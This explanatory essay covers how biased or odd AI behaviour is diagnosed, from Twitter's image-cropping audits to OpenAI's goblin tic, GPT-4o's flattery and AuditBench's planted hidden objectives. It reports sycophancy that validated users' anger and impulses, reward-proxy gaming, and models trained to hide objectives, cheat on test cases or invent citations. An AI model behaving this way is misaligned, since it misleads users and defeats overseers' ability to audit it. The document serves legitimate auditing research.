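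Other ways of choosing the focal point have their own faults. Random selection could crop the same photo differently at different times, which would confuse users. Averaging the highest-scoring points could place the crop between two people, and in Arcieri's picture it might show only white space. Both methods would reduce the effect of the difference in scores on who appears, but neither would remove the difference.

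### Four tests of the same question

Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, repeated the comparison with pictures modelled on Arcieri's. Each was 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with one face at the top, one at the bottom and a white gap between them. The faces came from the Chicago database, had neutral expressions and were resized to the same dimensions. The team made 500 pictures for each of the six pairs of groups and ran them through Twitter's released code. In the 500 pictures that paired a white woman with a Black man, the crop fell on the woman 448 times, or 90 percent, compared with 63.5 percent in Twitter's own audit.

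Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, later tested 22,500 pairs of faces from the Chicago database and its Indian extension. They also stacked the faces with a white gap between them, but kept each photo's original proportions because they had noticed that resizing affected the crops.

| Test | Pictures | Crops on the white or lighter-skinned face |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhu's 92 posts | Chicago portraits posted on Twitter | 43% |
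| Yee and colleagues | Celebrity photos side by side, with black padding | 54% |
| Thong and colleagues | Chicago and Indian portraits, stacked, original proportions | About 61% |
| Prabhu and colleagues | Chicago portraits, stacked, all resized to the same dimensions | 70% |

(The third figure comes from a rating system like the one used in chess, and it compares light and dark skin rather than racial groups.)

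Both tests used Chicago portraits, but the gap between 43 and 70 percent is too large to be chance. The mix of men and women may explain much of it. In the larger test, white women won 90 percent of their pairings with Black men, but white men won only 49 percent of theirs with Black women. A test made up mostly of the second kind of pair would find no racial preference. The layout may also have differed, and Prabhu's 92 posts went through the live site rather than the released code.

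None of the four percentages is the model's true rate of racial preference, because each depends on the test pictures. Prabhu and colleagues warn that they could radically change their results by altering one thing, such as the lighting, the brightness of the background or the ratio of height to width. A company or a critic could therefore choose pictures that support the conclusion they want. The three large tests agree on the direction, which is somewhat reassuring, although two of them used many of the same faces.

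The hue of a person's skin matters as well as its lightness. Thong and colleagues found that the crop chose redder skin over yellower skin about 58 percent of the time, and that faces with light, yellowish skin and faces with dark, reddish skin did not differ significantly in how often they were chosen. A racial label combines these features with many others. *Future research directions*, a page of open questions from Prabhu's website, suggests that physical measurements of a face, such as the width of the nose, might predict the crop better than the person's race does.

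The outside team also ran its pictures through croppers from Google and Apple. Google's put the crop on the white space in 17 to 22 percent of cases. Apple's, which had also learned from eye movements, chose the Black face in 1,533 of the 2,000 pictures that paired a Black person with a white one. Training on gaze therefore doesn't necessarily produce a preference for white faces. (In an interview in Computer Vision News (2022), Birhane said that Apple's algorithm preferred white faces too, but the counts in the paper show the reverse.)

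### Crops that missed the head

The two audits disagree most about the complaint that previews focused on women's bodies. Many users saw this as an automated *male gaze*, a term from film theory for depicting women as objects for men to look at. Users suggested that the people whose eye movements trained the model might have looked at women's chests and legs, and that the model might have learned to favor the same areas.

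Yee and colleagues tested cropping on 100 photos of female celebrities and 100 of male celebrities. Every photo was at least 1.25 times as tall as it was wide, which made it more likely to show the whole body, and had more than one region with high scores. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, and those centred on details such as the number on a sports shirt or a badge. The team also tested ten photos of women and ten of men showing more skin, for example in low-cut tops or with bare chests, and the focal points were still on heads or shirts.

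Prabhu and colleagues started from the complaints instead. They noticed that the previews users had posted all came from red-carpet events. The photos were tall, showed the whole body and had a backdrop covered in company and event logos. The tweets mentioned the Emmys (television awards) and the ESPYs (sports awards). This led the team to Walt Disney Television's Flickr account, where they selected 336 photos of women from seven albums.

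The team ran these photos through Twitter's cropper and labelled the results by hand. They judged that 138 of the 336 crops, or 41 percent, resembled the ones users had complained about. The rate ranged from 19 percent for the 2016 Emmys to 79 percent for the 2016 ESPYs.

Both audits can be right because they measured the cropper on different kinds of photo. Suppose that one photo in twenty is a full-body picture in front of logos, and that crops miss the head in 41 percent of those photos and 1 percent of the others. All of these figures except the 41 percent are invented. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 41 + 0.95 × 1, or 3 percent. Chance can't explain the company's figure if its photos were like the ones on the red carpet, because three misses in 100 are very unlikely when the true rate is above about 8.5 percent.

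The shape of the photos helps explain why the cropper did so badly on red carpet photos. Most of the Disney photos were 2,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. The previews in the test were wide, so each could show only 1,120 pixels, or 37 percent, of the height. If the focal point is halfway down such a photo, the preview starts 940 pixels from the top, which is usually below the head. In a close-up portrait, the same error would probably still leave much of the face in view.

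Neither figure measures how often this happened on Twitter, because neither team sampled the photos that people uploaded there. The 41 percent also depends on how many photos each album contributed. The Emmys album supplied 127 of the 336 photos and had the lowest rate, so giving every album equal weight would raise the average to 47 percent. Photos from one event also share a backdrop, so the team's margin of error, about five points, is too small for predicting the rate at another event.

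The public errors were still very useful to the outside auditors. The errors had the event, shape and backdrop in common, a pattern that a team sampling at random might have needed thousands of photos to notice. An auditor who ignored the complaints and tested ordinary portraits could truthfully report that the fault was rare, even though anyone who posted pictures from an awards ceremony would encounter it constantly.

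### Why the visible pattern pointed to the wrong cue

Users were right that the previews showed women's bodies, but the crop was probably drawn to logos and accessories rather than to the bodies themselves. When Prabhu and colleagues looked at the model's scores in examples of the bad crops, they found the focal points on an accessory the woman was wearing, on an event logo or on a sponsor's logo behind her. If the logo was level with her waist, the preview showed her waist, but if it was near her head, the preview looked normal even though the focal point was still on the logo. The 41 percent therefore leaves out some cases in which the focal point missed the face.

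The two audits found different rates of bad crops, but their results suggest the same likely cause. The company's few misses involved shirt numbers and badges, in photos of both men and women. If the model had learned to select women's bodies, the low-cut tops should have produced many more bad crops than they did, although ten photos is a small sample.

This evidence is better than a guess from the previews alone because it comes from the scores that decided the crop, but it isn't an experiment on the logos. A direct test would be to blur the logos in a red-carpet photo and see whether the focal point moves to the face. The 336 photos were also all of women, so they can't show whether women got worse crops than men. Photos of men in front of the same backdrops would help with that comparison.

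The comparison with the other croppers suggests that using gaze as a proxy for importance may not have been the only mistake. People do look at text, but Twitter's model may also have predicted gaze poorly. On the same 336 photos, Apple's model always centred the crop on the face, and Google's crop failed to include the whole face in only three. Apple's documentation mentions signs and posters as things its model may pick out, so a model can respond to text and still give faces higher scores. The unanswered questions listed in *Future research directions* include why Twitter's model gave logos unusually high scores and how compressing a model affects its biases. Twitter had compressed its model to make it run faster, and compression can make a model more prone to errors on unfamiliar pictures.

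The crop can still be harmful despite having a different cause. Yee and colleagues point out that viewers, who know nothing about shirt numbers or saliency scores, see a woman's body without her head and interpret it in light of a long history of such pictures.

### The bias bounty

In July 2021 Twitter invited the public to find harms that its own audit had missed. Twitter called the contest the first of its kind in the industry (*Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, 2021). Entrants got the model and the cropping code and had one week.

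The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) describes the winning entries. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, generated realistic faces with different features and compared the scores the model gave them. The model favoured people who looked slim and young, with light or warm skin, smooth skin texture and stereotypically feminine features. The runners-up found that the cropper sometimes cut out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs. The third-placed entry showed that the cropper favoured Latin script over Arabic.

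Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, found that the crop was more likely to include emoji with lighter skin. Emoji were a good choice of input because versions in different skin tones are normally the same drawing. Differences in lighting, expression or camera quality therefore can't explain the result, though contrast with the background could.

Another entry showed how a preference for clutter and logos can look like a preference for a social group. In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő used the company's pairing method on photos of household items and rooms from families with different incomes. The cropper favoured the poorer household's ceilings, floors and walls, but the richer household's detergent, shampoo and spices. A preference for wealth or poverty can't explain both results. After looking at the score maps, Verő suggested that the model favoured clutter, shiny objects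 and logos. Poorer homes tend to have more cluttered rooms, and richer ones more branded products and fuller shelves. Verő did not test this by adding clutter or removing logos, but a preference for one such cue would explain both results.

These entries were quick investigations rather than full audits. Kulynych said there had not been enough time for rigour, but thought this was acceptable if a bounty reveals possible harms early. In a post quoted by Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*, Twitter concluded that biases "seem to be embedded in the core saliency model". The generated faces and emoji support this as a claim about what the model's output depends on, but they don't show that training caused the dependence.

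Volunteers in eye-tracking studies are often university students, and Jutta Williams, a product lead on Twitter's ethics team, told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021) that the model multiplied an unconscious bias a hundred million times. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) complicates her theory about the training, because it found that viewers tend to look at the same places in a picture but differ in how long they look at each. More varied volunteers might therefore have changed the scores less than one would expect, at least for a model that learns only where people look.

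### What Twitter changed

Twitter changed how it displayed photos rather than trying to repair the model. In March 2021 it began testing previews that show photos of standard proportions in full on phones. In May it released them to everyone and let users see how a photo would look before they posted it. The company said that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop a picture. In their audit, Yee and colleagues had similarly argued that even if the model had split the focal points equally between all groups, it would still have imposed one idea of what matters in a photo on the person who posted it.

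The model continued to crop some pictures on Twitter's website for at least four months after the company had decided that people should do the cropping. In September 2021 a Twitter manager told Tech Brew that decommissioning the model was still "a work in progress", and that the company was still working on bringing uncropped photos to the website.

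## Confirming the cause from training records and model internals

Twitter's cropper probably responded to logos, but the audits couldn't explain why, because either the eye-tracking data or the model's compression could have produced the same crops. Behavioural tests can show that an output depends on a cue, but finding out why takes evidence from training or from inside the model.

People who discuss a misfire often attribute a goal to the system, for example by saying that a chatbot flatters users because it aims to please them. Behaviour is a poor guide to goals because it also depends on how competently the system pursues them.

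### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. It describes an agent as a *reward function*, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

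Suppose a chatbot can answer each business plan with either praise or criticism, and it praises all of them, including the terrible ones. Each row of this table is a complete explanation of that behavior.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Praise scores 1, criticism 0 | Picks the action with the highest score |
| Praise scores −1, criticism 0 | Picks the action with the lowest score |
| Every action scores 0 | Ignores the scores and always praises |
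| An accurate verdict scores 1, an inaccurate one 0 | Picks the verdict it expects to score highest, but mistakes every plan for a good one |

The top row describes a competent flatterer, and the bottom row describes an honest judge who can't recognise a bad plan. Testing the system on more business plans won't help an observer choose between the rows, because every row predicts praise for every plan. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

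Armstrong and Mindermann show that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the two middle rows, even though they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Since these together determine the behaviour, that program can't be much shorter than one that describes the behaviour alone. Contrived explanations come close to this minimum because they need only a description of the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "score 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else". Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

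They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the agent's particular biases. The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, and that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions may not fit a chatbot.

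Which explanation is correct matters when somebody changes the system. If the chatbot praises bad plans because it can't tell they are bad, a more capable version should criticise more of them. But a more capable version may just write more convincing praise if training rewarded praise.

Developers have evidence that the observer in this theorem lacks, and outsiders have some of it when developers publish their models in full. Each kind of evidence helps answer a different question.

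| Inside evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often an error occurs, and under which settings | Why those settings produce it |
| Reward scores | Training favoured outputs with a certain feature | Whether this caused the habit in the finished model |
| Training data | The model saw examples of the feature | Whether it learned the habit from them |
| *Checkpoints*, copies saved during training | When the habit appeared | Which of several simultaneous influences caused it |
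| Retraining without one ingredient | Whether that ingredient made a difference | How the model carries out the habit |
| A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | Information about a feature is present | Whether the output depends on it |
| Transplanting internal activity from one run into another | Changing that activity changes the output | How training produced the arrangement |

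### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced an error from complaints to a probable cause. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began to examine ChatGPT's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

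Complaints grew after the release of GPT-5.4, which Gizmodo dates to March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including the warning "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI then compared usage across ChatGPT's settings. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and one option, "Nerdy", produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. The remaining 97.5 percent of responses therefore contained 33.3 percent of the mentions, and

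mentions per Nerdy response / mentions per other response = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A general fashion for goblins on the internet is unlikely to explain this concentration, but a factor of 78 doesn't show that training caused it. The Nerdy setting added a system prompt that told the model to be playful, which could produce goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

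OpenAI withdrew the setting in mid-March. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned as rarely as everyone else did, total mentions should have fallen by about 66 percent. OpenAI saw a drop in one version of GPT-5.4 and attributes it to the withdrawal. The drop is good evidence that the setting affected responses while people were using the model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the setting's prompt from that of the training behind it.

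OpenAI found evidence about training in the reward scores. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI had wanted a playful style, and creature metaphors apparently served as a proxy for it in the reward.

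An answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, so these comparisons aren't quite minimal pairs. To test whether the word itself raised the score, OpenAI could replace "goblin" with "problem" in each answer and score it again. The 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

The reward applied only when the model was training with the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without it during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. This is the most likely explanation, though the same pattern would appear if something else in that training run made creature words more common under every prompt.

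OpenAI also describes a way for the habit to grow from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training. If rewarded answers contain goblins, some of the examples will too, and a model trained on them will produce more. GPT-5.5 was never released with a Nerdy setting but used creature words even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in its training examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

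GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning creatures to Codex, its coding tool. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, either the removal or the filtering could be responsible. Training the same model twice, with and without the reward, would show how much the reward contributed, but it would be expensive.

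The account doesn't explain why the creatures first appeared. A reward can only favour words that the model already produces occasionally. Programmers have long blamed gremlins for unexplained faults, so the first mentions may have come from their writing. OpenAI could check this by giving the Nerdy prompt to a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and counting the creatures it mentions.

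It also doesn't give absolute rates. A 175 percent rise could take a word from one answer in a million to nearly three, or from one in a hundred to nearly three. The published shares set a rough upper limit. Assuming each answer counts at most once, even if every Nerdy answer mentioned a goblin, no more than 1/78, or 1.3 percent, of other answers would. A conversation with ten non-Nerdy answers would then have at most a 13 percent chance of mentioning a goblin.

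Yet pants2 estimated that goblins appeared in more than half of conversations. Perhaps pants2 had chosen the Nerdy setting, or used a model that mentioned goblins much more often than the ChatGPT average. Conversations with goblins in them are also easier to remember, which may have inflated the estimate.

### What outsiders guessed and what they could have tested

The instruction in Codex made the habit famous. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes it as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". People who found the instruction soon proposed explanations. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI published its account, collected several.

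The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of the people who rate answers for training had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Another guess was that heavy training on programming problems had led the model to associate strange faults with curses or creatures. Earlier, users discussing GPT-5.4 had proposed that the words were a hidden watermark, or that "gremlin" was a compact way to describe a messy problem. One sceptic thought the model might have no unusual habit, and that the prompt writer might not have known the old engineering sense of "gremlin".

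The post's author tested the models for about an hour. GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. Five GPT models were asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and they mentioned goblins in two of 50 answers without a system prompt and in none of 50 with the Codex instructions. The author concluded that the goblins probably didn't come from training feedback, because otherwise they would have shown up in these tests.

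That conclusion was wrong because the tests didn't measure the habit that training had rewarded. OpenAI's reward gave higher scores to metaphors that used creatures, and a model can learn to call a tax rule a goblin without becoming more likely to say "goblin" when asked to name an animal. The samples were also too small. If a word appears in 1 percent of answers, a sample of ten answers will miss it about 90 percent of the time.

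A better test would have counted creatures in ordinary explanations. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the share of eligible responses that contain a pattern and, separately, the share in which it is unnecessary. That way, a goblin in an answer about Tolkien doesn't count against the model. The paper also recommends reporting answer length, since longer answers have more room for any word.

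Until mid-March, anyone could have asked ChatGPT the same few hundred questions under each personality setting. Suppose goblins appeared in 7.8 percent of Nerdy answers and 0.1 percent of the others (both rates are invented). In a hundred answers from each setting, about eight Nerdy answers would mention goblins, and probably none of the others would. The chance that no Nerdy answer would mention them is about 1 in 3,000.

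Some outsiders had the traffic data to measure how often models used creature words. Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, plotted these words in its own traffic and confirmed that GPT models had been using them more over time. Combining this with a test of the personality settings would have shown when the habit occurred and under which settings.

Outsiders could also have given a playful prompt like Nerdy's to older GPT models and to other companies' models. If only the recent GPT models had mentioned goblins in response, the prompt alone couldn't have been the cause, and outsiders would have suspected training. But this test couldn't have identified the reward that favoured goblins. Wu and colleagues write that public user reports "cannot isolate training mechanisms inside individual services".

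A commenter on the forum post later said Alexander was right. OpenAI's findings support the idea that training exaggerated a preference for goblins in the scores, but OpenAI doesn't say that human raters had this preference. The scores may have come from another model.

### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI gave a less certain explanation of an earlier and more serious fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

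OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

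Combined rewards can produce such a shift suddenly. In this invented example, an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.8. If user feedback has weight *w*, then

score = (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × user feedback

The flattering answer outscores the honest one only when *w*, the weight on user feedback, exceeds 0.6. If two changes each gave user feedback, or something similar to it, a weight of 0.35, either would be harmless alone, but together they would bring the weight to 0.7 and training would begin to favour flattery. This may be why each part of the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it individually.

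OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Neither post reports how the rewards scored flattering answers, the kind of measurement that made the goblin account convincing. OpenAI normally tests small training changes separately before combining them. If it kept those separate versions, it could have run the same flattery test on each one and on the combined model to see which change or combination increased the flattery.

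Other research makes it plausible that user feedback played a role. Wu and colleagues review an earlier study of five AI assistants in which people often preferred answers that matched their own views. They also describe experiments in which people gave higher trust and preference ratings to assistants that validated them, even though the validation made them less willing to repair a conflict.

In another study in the review, researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. Because the researchers changed the training, this is direct evidence that training for warmth can make models agree too readily, though it doesn't show that the same thing happened to GPT-4o.

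OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it, and those users seemed to like it. Unlike the public complaints, the test had a known number of users and a comparison group. But it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so it relied on much the same proxy as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on the test.

OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their impressions were better evidence of the fault than a controlled experiment that measured the wrong thing.

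### Searching for a planted fault

Nobody can be sure that OpenAI found every cause of the goblins or the flattery. To test a method of investigation, researchers need models whose hidden faults they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and conceal this. Three of four blinded teams then found the hidden objective.

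Such a contest can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator and 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model, for instance, invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. It then used one of two methods to train each model not to disclose the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt allowed ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

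| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also make it continue plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Also make it write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Also dictate how its answers begin, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Also alter its internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

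The three most successful tools don't look inside the model at all. The public may still need special access, because ordinary users of a commercial chatbot usually can't make it continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation.

These tools seem to work partly by exposing the training data. Plain-text continuation worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, finding it in more than 80 percent of attempts. Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator had one such model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Whisper's subtitle credits similarly revealed what its training examples looked like.

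Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Altering the models to encourage honesty did harm because they then often admitted to faults they didn't have.

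One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. A tool that divides a model's internal activity into interpretable features found one related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator saw this clue but asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training changes only a small part of a model, while a habit learned over a long training run may be spread more widely. Their main results also come from a single underlying model. A more capable investigator might make better use of the tools for inspecting the model's internals.

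### Reading and transplanting a model's internal states

A chatbot that recommends walking to a car wash may have failed to register that the car has to be there, or it may have registered this without using it. To find out which, Li, Krishnan and Padman examined the internals of two open-weight models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026). The three researchers had also worked on the earlier study that varied the distance to the car wash.

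A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The team recorded these numbers at the end of each question in CORE-100, the set of questions with and without a hidden requirement. They then trained a probe to tell the two versions apart using only these numbers, and tested it on questions left out of its training. At the best layer, the probe was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

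The models therefore contain information that distinguishes the versions. This information may not amount to knowledge of the requirement, because the versions also differ in wording. At layer 1, where the models had done very little processing, the probe already scored 71.5 and 73.0 percent, so some of its success may come from typical words such as "gift card".

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe's readings correlated only weakly with how strongly the models favoured the right answer (0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B).

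To test use directly, Li and colleagues transplanted an internal state:

1. They gave the model a version of the question that states the requirement outright, and saved its numbers at the probe's best layer.
2. They gave it the original question, in which the requirement is only implied.
3. They replaced the numbers at the end of that question with the saved ones and let the model finish.
4. They measured the change in ln(probability of the right answer) − ln(probability of the tempting wrong answer).

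They repeated this with the versions that have no requirement, where the transplant should change nothing.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, requirement implied | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, no requirement | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, requirement implied | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no requirement | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, the transplant multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590, so the transplanted state clearly affects the model's answer. The effect was much smaller when the owner only wanted a gift card. If the state had simply carried over the answer "drive", it should have pushed the model strongly towards "drive" in that case too.

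Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a clean repair, because the odds of the right answer fell by more than half where there was no requirement. The scores also don't show how many wrong answers became right, because they are averages and Qwen3-14B already favoured the right answer on average before the transplant.

The transplant had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The team concludes that this model has the information but does not pass it to the part that decides the answer. That may be true, but the experiment replaced the numbers at only one layer and one position, so the model might use the same information elsewhere. The team acknowledges that a transplant across several layers might work.

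GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B both choose correctly about 76 percent of the time when the requirement is implied, and a probe can detect the requirement in both, but they responded very differently to the same intervention. When there is no requirement, GPT-OSS-20B is right 86.8 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 76.5 percent. An investigator who looked only at questions with the requirement, and used the probe but not the intervention, would probably have given both models the same diagnosis.

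### Following a habit through training

Probes and transplants show how a finished model works, but not how it came to work that way. An investigator could repeat them on checkpoints saved during training to see when that way of working appeared. Most commercial developers don't release these checkpoints, but some open projects do.

The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research on whether reinforcement learning makes models favour whatever their grader likes over the intended task. The researchers in the original study took checkpoints from different stages of training and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user or the law, likes. They then tracked which of the two the model tried to please. vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model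 with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training.

This experiment goes beyond the passive observation in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it changes what the model believes and measures the response. It still requires an assumption about the planner. Siding with the grader after learning what the grader likes is evidence of a goal only if the model uses its beliefs competently to pursue one.

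Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This method might show how much of the increase in goblins came from the Nerdy reward and how much from other rewards in the same run. Outsiders could use it only if the developer shared its training records.
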